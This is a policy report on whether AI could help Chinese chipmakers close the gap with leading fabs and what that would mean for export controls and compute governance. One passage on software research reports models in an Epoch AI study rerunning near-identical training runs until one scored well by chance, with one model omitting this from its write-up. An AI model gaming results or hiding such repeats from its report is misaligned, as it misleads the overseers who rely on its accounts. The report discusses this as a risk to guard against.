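Halving the number of rounds saves more time than making diagnosis ten times faster, so the evidence on rounds matters most. In Lam Research's etching game, an engineer and an algorithm working in turn would have needed about a fifth fewer rounds than the engineer alone, though only for one simulated step. Micron's faster start on its newest memory process would be consistent with a larger cut if AI caused it. But the best model in the TwinLab-Bench trials scored less than half the available marks for planning its own experiments. Some faults also appear only when a fab runs wafers in large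 numbers, and better planning will not reveal them any earlier. A cut of a fifth therefore seems a fair guess for the near future, and a cut of half seems optimistic.

A follower must also order machines, build the fab and raise output, so faster process development shortens only part of the catch-up. If development takes half the total time and AI cuts development to 57 per cent of its former length, the whole catch-up takes about 79 per cent as long, which makes the follower about 27 per cent faster.

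### A leader that also speeds up

Meanwhile the leader keeps moving. If both companies advance at a steady pace, the time a follower needs to draw level is

years = gap in nodes / (follower's nodes per year − leader's nodes per year)

Suppose a follower is three nodes behind and advances 0.8 nodes a year, while the leader advances 0.5. The table shows what a 25 per cent speed-up does, depending on who gets it.

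| Who AI speeds up by 25% | Follower's pace | Leader's pace | Years to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 |
| The follower only | 1.0 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.625 | 8 |
| The leader only | 0.8 | 0.625 | About 17 |

An equal percentage speed-up still helps the follower catch up, because the follower is already advancing faster and so gains more nodes a year from it. The leader would have to speed up by 40 per cent to offset a 25 per cent speed-up by the follower.

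The result changes if the follower's aim is to make a particular chip. AI shortens the time the follower needs to reach today's leading node from 3.75 years to three, whatever the leader does in the meantime.

The weakest assumption is that the follower moves faster than the leader. SMIC took more than three years to move from its first 7 nm process to a denser version, an advance of less than a full node, so its recent pace was at most about 0.3 nodes a year. At that pace SMIC falls further behind, and speeding it up by 25 per cent would only slow the widening of the gap. Its lack of EUV machines probably explains much of its slow pace. Rapidus has not yet brought any node into production, so its pace can't be measured.

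### How good automated research is now

A tenfold speed-up of thinking work is far beyond what AI companies have measured in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. In October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

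The 46 per cent figure gives a rough value for s. If all the tasks are the same length, the successful ones take no human time and the failed ones take as long as before, then 54 per cent of the work is left and s is about 1.9. With f at 0.3, 86 per cent of the catch-up time would remain. The true value of s could be higher or lower. Researchers may save time by building on a failed attempt, but they also have to check the work, and they probably choose jobs that suit the agents.

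Errors also build up over a longer project. If a job consists of five such tasks in a row and nobody corrects the failures, agents that succeed 46 per cent of the time on each task finish the job about 2 per cent of the time, and agents that succeed 79 per cent of the time finish it 31 per cent of the time. In software, people can step in cheaply and try again. OpenAI can also afford many attempts. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000.

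In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested something closer to a follower's problem by asking agents to rediscover an improvement that people had already made. The improvement was a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The researchers chose it because it came from a paper that two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had never seen. They gave each model 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access, and asked it to beat a strong existing method.

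GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent after accounting for how much its method slowed training. Most of that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

The paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still did not match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the technique from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and stopped after several bad results. Fable 5 did not match the original even when the researchers gave it the paper's text in a separate run. Collins's laser builders had much the same trouble with published instructions. However, Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models a year older would have done far worse.

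*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gives similar evidence. In two case studies, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the people who wrote the paper graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a review for the evaluator METR, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Estimates of s from the end of 2026 may therefore be out of date within months.

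### Why software results may not carry over to fabs

Software research has the conditions in which AI learns fastest. Forethought points out that AI companies can generate the training data they need and watch their own researchers at work. Most experiments are also quick to repeat. An agent running on 100 processors can use 3,000 processor-hours in 30 hours, while a process engineer waits longer than that for one short run of wafers.

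An AI company that wants faster progress will automate its own software work first, because that brings the earliest gains. Forethought expects it to work next on chip designs that existing factories can make. Work that requires changes inside the fab comes later, so the best AI developers may give process engineering little attention for some time.

The agents' misleading reports would also do more harm in a fab. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 made little progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats. Owen and Bye found the problem by reading the transcripts and checking the results.

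Yield also varies by chance. Suppose a recipe yields 40 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of five points between batches. If an agent ran 20 identical batches and reported the best one, it would typically report about 49 per cent, nine points too high. Confirming the result on fresh full runs would take another three months. A fab can guard against this by deciding in advance which batches count, but only if its managers know they need to.

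More may carry over than these examples suggest. A follower does not need a new idea, and much of its work resembles the engineering that the agents in the two case studies did without help. OpenAI's agents were best at watching training runs for trouble, which is similar to watching an etcher for drift. In a simulated laboratory, *Micius-Flash*, the open engineering model, ran a battery experiment from start to finish. It changed the load, read the meters, and estimated the battery's voltage to within a few thousandths of a volt, though its estimate of the internal resistance was out by 11 per cent. The experiment took 25 minutes, so the model could go back and check its readings before submitting its answer.

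### Beijing's plan for AI in chipmaking

Chinese officials are already paying for AI in chipmaking. In August 2026 the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, an industrial district in the city's south-east, issued a plan called AI4Chip for 2026 to 2028. Sun (2026) calls it the country's first policy devoted to using AI in the chip industry, in *北京亦庄发布全国首个AI4Chip专项政策*, a report in China's Science and Technology Daily. The plan's stated purpose is to change an industry that depends on human experience and physical trial and error. These are close to the two things that hold followers back, which are unwritten know-how and the need to run repeated rounds of wafers.

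The plan contains 20 tasks in five groups. One group covers AI-driven production lines, packaging, testing and factory control software. Another covers equipment and materials, and companies are to use digital twins and simulation to develop machines and key parts. The others cover chip design, a common technical base, and supporting resources such as computing power, industry datasets, specialised models and trained staff. The district will offer "computing vouchers" and "model vouchers" to cut the cost of adopting AI for chip companies, and it will look for new ways to get them to share data.

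The plan matters more than an ordinary district policy because of where it applies. According to Beijing Daily's *北京经开区发布首个人工智能赋能集成电路专项政策* (2026), more than 400 chip companies operate in the district, with combined business of over 130 billion yuan (about $18 billion). They include SMIC, the toolmaker Naura and an arm of the memory maker CXMT. A tool that worked at SMIC could quickly reach a supplier or a neighbouring fab.

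By 2028 the district wants three to five internationally influential companies in the field and at least ten model applications that others can copy. It could meet both targets without raising any fab's yield. The plan is only a few months old, so it has no results yet.

Other Chinese plans have similar aims. A January 2026 plan from eight national departments prioritizes integrating AI with manufacturing and aims for a secure domestic supply of core AI technology by 2027 (Science and Technology Daily's *China Sets Date for AI-Industry Integration* (2026)). The five-year plan for electronics manufacturing, released in September, puts chips first and seeks "full-chain breakthroughs" (Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026)). The city of Beijing also plans to build autonomous laboratories, in which software runs the experiments (Beijing Municipal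 Government's *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* (2026)). Such laboratories could help find new materials, but they would not shorten the time a wafer spends in a fab.

### AI agents for chip design

Chinese companies seem to have made more visible progress with AI in chip design than in manufacturing. In *AI agents have quadrupled the speed of chip development in China*, Alexandrova (2026) credits the speed-up to agents in design software. Her article appeared on a gadget news site, so the fourfold figure needs better support, but a large speed-up is plausible because design is mostly software work. A designer can simulate a circuit in minutes or hours and correct it before anyone makes a mask.

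*Micius-Flash* describes how the model designed a small circuit that finds edges in images, using an academic 45 nm design kit. The first layout was too slow because signals had to pass through too much logic in one clock cycle. The model read the timing reports, split the calculation into shorter stages and adjusted the control signals to match. The finished layout passed its checks at 100 MHz, far below the several thousand MHz of phone processors. The timing reports listed exactly which signals were late, but a process engineer has no comparable list when memory cells fail.

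Faster design does not improve the process that makes the chip. If Huawei designed its next phone processor in six months instead of two years, SMIC would still make it at N+3 density and yields. Good design can partly make up for a weak process, for example by using specialised circuits that waste fewer transistors, and Huawei has invested heavily in this. But Liu Gang, a Chinese economist, told the state-run Global Times that advanced manufacturing is a key area where China still trails, and that a new chip architecture is not enough if manufacturing capacity cannot keep up (Ma 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*).

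### Which models and how much computing power followers have

On its own computers, a Chinese fab can run capable open models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Micius-Flash, which is based on Qwen. Even a fab that could open an account with OpenAI would probably not send OpenAI its process data. On a test of multi-step semiconductor engineering, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87 per cent, against 62 for Micius-Flash, 57 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 45 for the Qwen model. The gap was much smaller on narrower jobs, and on one test of writing circuit code, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Micius-Flash all scored 79 per cent.

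In the model of the race between two companies, if the leader gains 25 per cent from AI, a follower that gains about 16 per cent draws level in ten years, the same as if neither used AI. A follower that gains only 10 per cent needs nearly 12 years. In the model, a delay sets the follower back less than a permanently smaller gain. If the follower gets the 25 per cent gain two years after the leader, it draws level after about nine years, a year later than if both had started together but still sooner than without AI.

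Computing power is scarce for Chinese AI developers but probably not for fabs. Beijing had 60,000 petaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025, after adding 38,000 that year, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, and an Nvidia H100 processor manages about one petaflop in the number format AI usually uses. If the city counts in the same format, its total equals roughly 60,000 H100s. The two gigawatts that Dylan Patel estimated for OpenAI or Anthropic could power more than a million H100s.

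Yet 60,000 processors would take only about three minutes to supply the 3,000 processor-hours that Epoch AI gave each agent. A fab needs a tiny part of the city's capacity to classify defects or tune an etch. Large simulations and training a leading general model need more. Domestic supply is growing too. Ma reports that Huawei expects its next Ascend AI processor in early 2027, three quarters ahead of its original plan, and that the processor maker Moore Threads has adapted its platform to run DeepSeek, Qwen and Zhipu models.

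### Production data

Data from working fabs will be harder to get than models or computing power. SMIC has records from three versions of its 7 nm process, and CXMT announced in September 2026 that its fifth generation of memory chips was in mass production, so both companies have dealt with yield problems on fairly advanced products. But the leaders have processed far more wafers, which gives them more examples of rare faults. If a fault spoils one wafer in 20,000, a fab with records of a million wafers has about 50 examples, while one with records of 60,000 has about three.

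Pooling data would narrow the gap, and officials are trying to arrange it. A separate Beijing plan calls for 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 100 advanced industrial agents across all of manufacturing by 2028, according to *北京推动人工智能赋能工业互联网高质量发展* (Lu, 2026), a report in a Chinese electronics newspaper. Chipmakers have good reasons to resist, since SMIC's wafer records would show a competitor where its process is weak and how it copes. A company under pressure to share could hand over only its least useful data. But the government has already ordered SMIC to license its processes to Hua Hong, so it could probably force a wider exchange.

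Shared records would also be hard to use because fabs run different machines, name the same fault differently and set their own limits for what counts as a failure. Someone who knows the fabs would have to match their records before a model could learn from them. Chinese fabs couldn't pool data that none of them has recorded, such as the faults that appear when a fab prints thousands of wafers a day with EUV light.

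## What faster catch-up would mean for export controls

AI mostly supplies knowledge, so it threatens export controls on advice and software more than controls on physical goods. Beijing can order Chinese chipmakers to pool their data but has no power to make a Dutch company sell them an EUV machine. Controls on equipment like this hold China back for as long as it can neither make the equipment nor do without it.

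### The rules in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls. Companies need a licence to export a controlled item. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse almost every application, while under case-by-case review they weigh each one on its merits.

The Trump administration loosened the rules for finished AI chips in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and less powerful chips to case-by-case review for customers in China. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is roughly the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H200 performs nearly 1,000 trillion operations a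 second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is just under 16,000.

Under the revised U.S. policy, a company exporting chips to China must show that the sale will not delay American orders. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and an independent U.S. laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The law firm Covington notes in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) that exports from other countries still face a presumption of denial. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore enter the United States on their way to China, and the government collects a quarter of their price as an import fee. No chips had moved under the new policy as of late February 2026, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026).

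In November BIS also tightened its rules on remote access to chips. Since 2009 the agency had held that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in a foreign data centre. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H200s) to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

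The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) had already reminded exporters that a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence just as its parent does.

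The rules on chipmaking machines depend on the Netherlands and Japan as well as the United States. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, traces them. The Dutch government has barred EUV exports to China since 2019. In January 2023 the three governments reached an informal understanding on other lithography machines. Japan then widened its controls on equipment for immersion lithography. The Netherlands began requiring licences for advanced immersion scanners, but extended its controls to more of them, and to measurement and inspection tools, only in September 2024. Chinese fabs used the delay to stockpile. Companies that are not on the Entity List, an American blacklist, can still buy many of the older immersion machines.

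American rules also reach some goods made abroad with American technology. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended them, and AEI says the same rule restricted software that could unlock DUV machines for multi-patterning. Since October 2022, US persons, including citizens and permanent residents, have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China. ASML's staff may still service many DUV machines there.

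Both governments also trade away export controls. In September 2025, BIS extended its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, then suspended the rule within weeks. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs that suspension by two months, until 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China has paused its own controls on 16 American entities for almost the same two months as part of a trade agreement. A chipmaker planning a fab that will take three years to build cannot tell which of these rules will apply when the fab opens.

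### Which controls AI weakens

| Control | Barrier it relies on | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | All four, since China must make a substitute | Weakens it slowly, by raising Chinese yields |
| EUV machines | Equipment | Almost none for a fab; some help for teams trying to build a machine |
| DUV machines | Equipment | Does not replace a scanner, but gets more good chips from each |
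| Components | Equipment and materials | Very little |
| Machine software | Written knowledge | Weakens it considerably |
| Servicing | Tacit knowledge and spare parts | Replaces some advice but no parts |
| Work by US persons | Tacit knowledge | Weakens it gradually |

The controls on software look weakest. AI is good at writing code, and AEI cites reports that Chinese engineers were already building their own software to make 7 nm chips on older ASML machines. However, software can correct only errors that a scanner can sense and has the hardware to fix.

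Servicing combines advice with parts. A technician reads the machine's logs, works out which part has drifted, and adjusts or replaces it. China has several hundred DUV machines, which AEI says need specialised maintenance about every six months. If 300 of them were serviced twice a year, their logs would cover 600 services annually, showing how each machine behaved before and after. A model trained on those logs could learn which symptoms call for which adjustment, and a headset like the one that guided novices at Harvard could take a local technician through the work.

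AI cannot supply replacement lenses or light sources. Cymer, a Californian subsidiary of ASML, makes the light sources, and the laser chambers inside them wear out. Fabs could take parts from some scanners to repair others, but they would have fewer working scanners. A ban on servicing would therefore hurt fabs most if it covered parts. A ban on service visits alone would become less effective as local staff and their software improved.

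The rule on US persons, like TSMC's lead, depends on experienced engineers having judgement that no manual contains. AI might replace some of that judgement, but in Lam Research's etching game the expert was most useful at the start, when an algorithm had little data to use. The rule was never a complete barrier, because China can also hire engineers who are not American.

A change in licensing policy could affect China's supply of finished chips more than anything AI does inside a fab. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, the January rule would allow it to sell up to half a million to China. The American government estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Raising the yield by half would add up to 100,000.

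The new rule on remote access will not stop a fab from using AI either. A Chinese chipmaker could rent 750 H200s, just under the rule's threshold, and use 3,000 processor-hours in four hours, as much as Epoch AI gave each of its research agents.

### Closing the DUV loophole

AEI's report proposes tighter controls on DUV machines. Fedasiuk and Torres say Chinese buyers accounted for 70 per cent of ASML's immersion DUV sales in 2024, or about 90 machines. Each machine could process 275 wafers an hour, or about 2.4 million exposures a year if it ran nonstop. They estimate that the 90 machines could support production of several million 7 nm-class wafers.

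Their own inputs support a slightly lower figure. A 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and a dozen or so need two to four exposures, so each wafer needs about 100 exposures. Ninety machines used only for these wafers could process about 2.2 million a year.

Even so, Huawei needs very few of them. Fedasiuk and Torres put its 2026 target at 1.6 million logic dies (the processor chips for its AI products). At 65 dies per wafer and a 20 per cent yield, that takes about 123,000 wafers. Five machines running continuously could expose them all, or ten running half the time. This supports AEI's claim that China already has enough scanners to meet the target, and suggests that ending new sales would take years to constrain Huawei. But AEI names memory and packaging as further bottlenecks, and much of the fleet belongs to other companies or makes older chips.

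AEI wants Congress to do the following:

- **Control machines by what they can do.** Regulators would set limits on measurable properties such as aperture and alignment accuracy, and would stop relying on what the buyer says the machine is for. Controls on vital components would follow.
- **Presume denial for the whole country.** A Chinese company would no longer escape the rules because it was missing from the Entity List.
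- **Cut off servicing.** Allied companies would stop maintaining the machines already in China that can make near-frontier chips.

Fedasiuk and Torres propose that, if allies refused, Washington extend its rule on foreign-made products as a last resort. It could do this because ASML's machines contain American parts.

Faster process learning would make the capability limits harder to set. Whether a scanner can make 7 nm chips depends partly on how well its users predict and correct alignment errors, and AI helps them do this better. A limit that prevents 7 nm production today might no longer do so in three years, and tightening it would restrict more machines that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. Export rules also can't restrict equipment made in China. One of AEI's examples, a 28 nm machine that SMIC has tested for finer chips, appears to be a Chinese prototype.

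The servicing proposal would have the most immediate effect. Congress is considering a similar measure in the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill that would cover repairs, software updates and training (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). The bill would give allies 150 days to align their controls with America's or face American controls on their own tools (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*, 2026).

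The MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China provided more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024 and about a fifth in 2026. Some of that money pays for the next generation of machines, so losing it might also slow the leading chipmakers a little. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable". Fedasiuk and Torres expect friction with the Netherlands and retaliation from China, but think the bill is worth it.

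Congress had attached the bill to the annual defence budget. In early December Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 (IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026)). Any delay gives Chinese fabs another chance to stockpile machines and parts, as they did before September 2024.

### Whether controls speed up China's own industry

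Critics say the controls are counterproductive. The Brookings commentary argues that they shut American suppliers out of the best part of the world's largest chip market and let increasingly capable Chinese chips take their place. It cites James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who has documented export controls that backfired.

China's equipment purchases are some evidence for this. Domestic suppliers have gained much more market share in etching and deposition, where American toolmakers face tight controls, than in lithography, where ASML could keep selling DUV machines. But etchers are also easier to build than scanners, so the difference might have appeared anyway.

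China wanted its own industry well before the controls tightened in 2022. SMIC hired Liang Mong Song in 2017, and the signing bonuses for foreign-based experts date from 2019. But the controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers. A fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its wafers on an unproven scanner, and the scanner's makers cannot find its faults without a fab's wafers. If AI helps toolmakers learn more from each wafer, they will gain more from Chinese fabs losing foreign suppliers than they would have ten years ago, which would strengthen the critics' case on this point.

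A ban on ASML's immersion sales to China would still hurt Chinese fabs at first. Chinese plans reportedly call for about 20 domestic immersion scanners in 2027. If output then doubled every year, it would reach 80 in 2029 and 160 in 2030, when it would first exceed the roughly 90 that ASML sold to China in 2024. Chinese fabs would be short of new scanners for about three years, after which ASML would have permanently lost much of the Chinese market. The doubling is an assumption, and the domestic machines may remain worse for longer. Still, a ban would delay Chinese chipmakers only briefly while strengthening a competitor to ASML, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what happens during the delay.

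### Whether advanced AI would arrive first

Brookings makes the same point about the controls in general. It discusses an argument by Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and Tal Feldman that much depends on whether AI will soon become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at all intellectual work. If it does, delaying China by a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage. If not, Brookings says, the controls mainly cost American companies sales.

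Brookings concluded in February 2026 that AI progress had levelled off, so the government was right to loosen export controls. But the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents finished without help doubled between March and October, which undercuts that premise. The argument that controls should depend on the pace of AI progress still holds, and it now favours stricter controls.

AI may also come too late to defeat export controls. If the controls exist to buy time until advanced AI arrives, they need to last only until then. AI that could do the work of TSMC's process engineers would be very advanced, because the work involves long projects, slow physical experiments and little public data. American companies would probably have it first. Suppose it appeared in 2030, Chinese models matched it a year later, and Chinese fabs then needed three years of wafers to use it fully. The controls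 would have held until 2034, four years after that AI first appeared.

This assumes that AI won't help followers until it can do nearly everything, which is unlikely. Suppose a follower has ten years of work left at the start of 2027, and weaker AI makes it 10 per cent faster in 2027, 20 per cent faster in 2028, and ten points faster each year after that.

| By the end of | Years of work done without AI | Years of work done with AI |
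|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 2030 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 2032 | 6 | 8.1 |
| 2034 | 8 | All 10 |

The follower finishes early in 2034, almost three years sooner than without AI, but by the end of 2030 it has gained only one year. Gradual gains therefore do little damage to controls that need to last three or four years, but a great deal to those that need to last ten. The example may overstate AI's effect, because from 2029 it assumes a speed-up greater than the 27 per cent that seemed plausible for the near future.

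The argument is weaker when applied to the number of chips China can make. SMIC can supply more AI processors without a new node by raising its yield, which gives it more of them from the same wafers. Existing software might help with that, and controls on new machines do nothing to prevent it.

The controls also have purposes that do not depend on superintelligence. Morrison Foerster describes an effort to keep China from getting computing power for military and civilian AI. For a government worried about ordinary military uses, the delay never stops mattering, so even slow gains in catching up will eventually defeat its purpose.

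### Limits on models, data and people

If AI does erode the leaders' know-how, governments could try to protect it more directly, for example by keeping the strongest models away from followers. BIS tried a version of this in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which put export controls on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the control.

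A control on weights would not have covered ordinary use of a model. An engineer who sends a question to a model on an American server downloads no weights, and BIS has long held that using hosted software is not an export. Wiley says the November rule narrows that position without overturning it. To control use, governments would need a new rule with checks on customers' identities and probably on the subjects they ask about.

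In the earlier race between two companies, limits on AI access that cut the follower's gain from 25 to 10 per cent would delay it by about four years. The delay would be much shorter if Chinese open models were good enough for the work, as they already seem to be for some narrow tasks.

AI companies would lose customers because of the limits. The limits would also inconvenience many people, because a question about plasma chemistry could come from a student, a solar-panel maker or a process engineer in Shanghai. Unless the limits exempted TSMC and Samsung, which are also foreign companies, they would slow the leaders they were meant to protect.

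Protecting process data might achieve more than restricting AI models, since process data is harder for followers to get. A chipmaker could restrict which engineers see which files, keep its AI tools off outside networks, and limit what data suppliers take away. But engineers who cannot see each other's work solve the same problems twice, as probably happens in Huawei's secretive EUV project. Toolmakers also need their customers' data to improve their machines. These restrictions would therefore take away some of the speed that keeps TSMC ahead.

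A court case in Taiwan shows how hard this data is to guard. Since August 2025, prosecutors have been prosecuting a former TSMC yield engineer who had moved to Tokyo Electron, the Japanese toolmaker. From mid-2023 he met old colleagues in restaurants and private homes, where they logged in to TSMC's database remotely and he photographed the screens. He obtained more than ten confidential files, and the stolen data included 2 nm technology, according to *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report. Software that detects large downloads would probably have missed this theft.

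The court sentenced former TSMC engineer Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison and a second former engineer to six, under the National Security Act and other laws (中央社's *台積電洩密案 前工程師陳力銘判10年、陳韋傑6年定讞* (2026)). Two others received three and two years. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the appeals on 30 July 2026 (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026)). A Tokyo Electron employee who admitted destroying evidence received a suspended sentence (謝's *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (2026)). The leak went to a supplier in an allied country, where export controls aimed at China would not have applied.

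In a second case, this one involving China, prosecutors indicted four former TSMC employees in July 2026 for allegedly stealing technology to transfer there. This is Taiwan's first China-linked prosecution over what the law calls national core technologies (Chen (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*). One of the four, a former deputy manager, allegedly copied 21 documents, and the case grew out of an inquiry into a suspected spy network with links to the Chinese military (James (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*).

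Prosecutions cost a government little compared with a lost export market, but they can make honest engineers afraid to change jobs or talk to suppliers, and those moves and conversations help spread know-how among friendly companies. Prosecutions also don't reach people abroad. In 2019 ASML won $845 million in damages against XTAL, a company that former ASML employees had set up, but XTAL went bankrupt and one of those employees carried on in Beijing.

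AI would also weaken trade-secret law. The law generally punishes theft and breach of confidence but lets rivals work out the same thing independently or by taking a product apart. The court that barred Liang from Samsung relied on experts who found that Samsung's processes were growing more similar to TSMC's. If software can search for recipes that reproduce the features of a finished chip, two companies may reach similar processes without a leak. A defendant could then attribute the similarity to the search, and prosecutors would need to show how the files moved, as they could when someone photographed a screen.

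## What it would mean for governing advanced AI through computing power

Export controls use the scarcity of advanced chips to hold back particular countries. Some researchers want governments to use the same scarcity to monitor or limit AI development everywhere, including at home. This approach, called compute governance ("compute" is short for computing power), relies on governments knowing who makes AI chips and where the chips go. Keeping track of both would become harder if AI helped more chipmakers catch up.

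### Why chips are easier to control than software

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for governing AI through computing power. AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Once somebody publishes a dataset or an algorithm, others can easily copy it and nobody can take it back.

Chips have four properties that make them easier to control. They are detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of them in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres of 100 megawatts or more existed in 2023. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. They are quantifiable, because inspectors can count them and measure their speed. Finally, very few companies make them.

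Governments could use these properties to see who is training large models, steer chips towards useful work, or cut off developers who break the rules. They could do this while leaving most of the chip industry alone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres accounted for less than 1 per cent of chips made at 7 nm and below in 2022.

They compare chips with uranium, which international inspectors have tracked for decades. Chip production is easier to watch in one way, because some steps have only one manufacturer, while the nuclear goods that suppliers agree to control have between 6 and 59 each. But chips are harder to detect at borders because, unlike uranium, they aren't radioactive. A trained model can also leak, and someone who obtains its weights can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train.

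Faster catch-up directly threatens only the last of the four properties, concentrated production, since a Chinese chip is as easy to count or shut off as an American one. But the other three depend on it in practice, because chips are easy to count when they all come from a few factories, and refusing to sell a chip achieves little if the buyer can get one elsewhere.

### How concentrated the supply chain is

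Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures market concentration at each stage with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. American antitrust officials call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The table gives Akimitsu's figures as of July 2026.

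| Stage | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu also puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge processor manufacturing at 92 per cent. Competition at the leading edge may be growing. Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But these are still the only three companies at the leading edge, and none of them is Chinese.

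Revenue figures show no sign that the industry is becoming less concentrated. TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market rose from 69 per cent in late 2024 to 73 per cent in early 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*. SMIC took third place in the second quarter of 2026, and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that it was closing the gap with Samsung. These figures include older kinds of chip, so they are weak evidence about SMIC's progress towards making the most advanced ones.

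According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's advanced packaging by value in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor production. This suggests that inspectors should look at packaging plants, where they would see mostly AI chips, rather than at fabs, where they would see mostly chips for phones, computers and other products. A follower that used AI to solve its processor yield problems would still need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, each of which takes its own know-how.

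### A plan that depends on counting chips

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide they must. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that sees human extinction as a likely result of current AI development. He assumes a plan based on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

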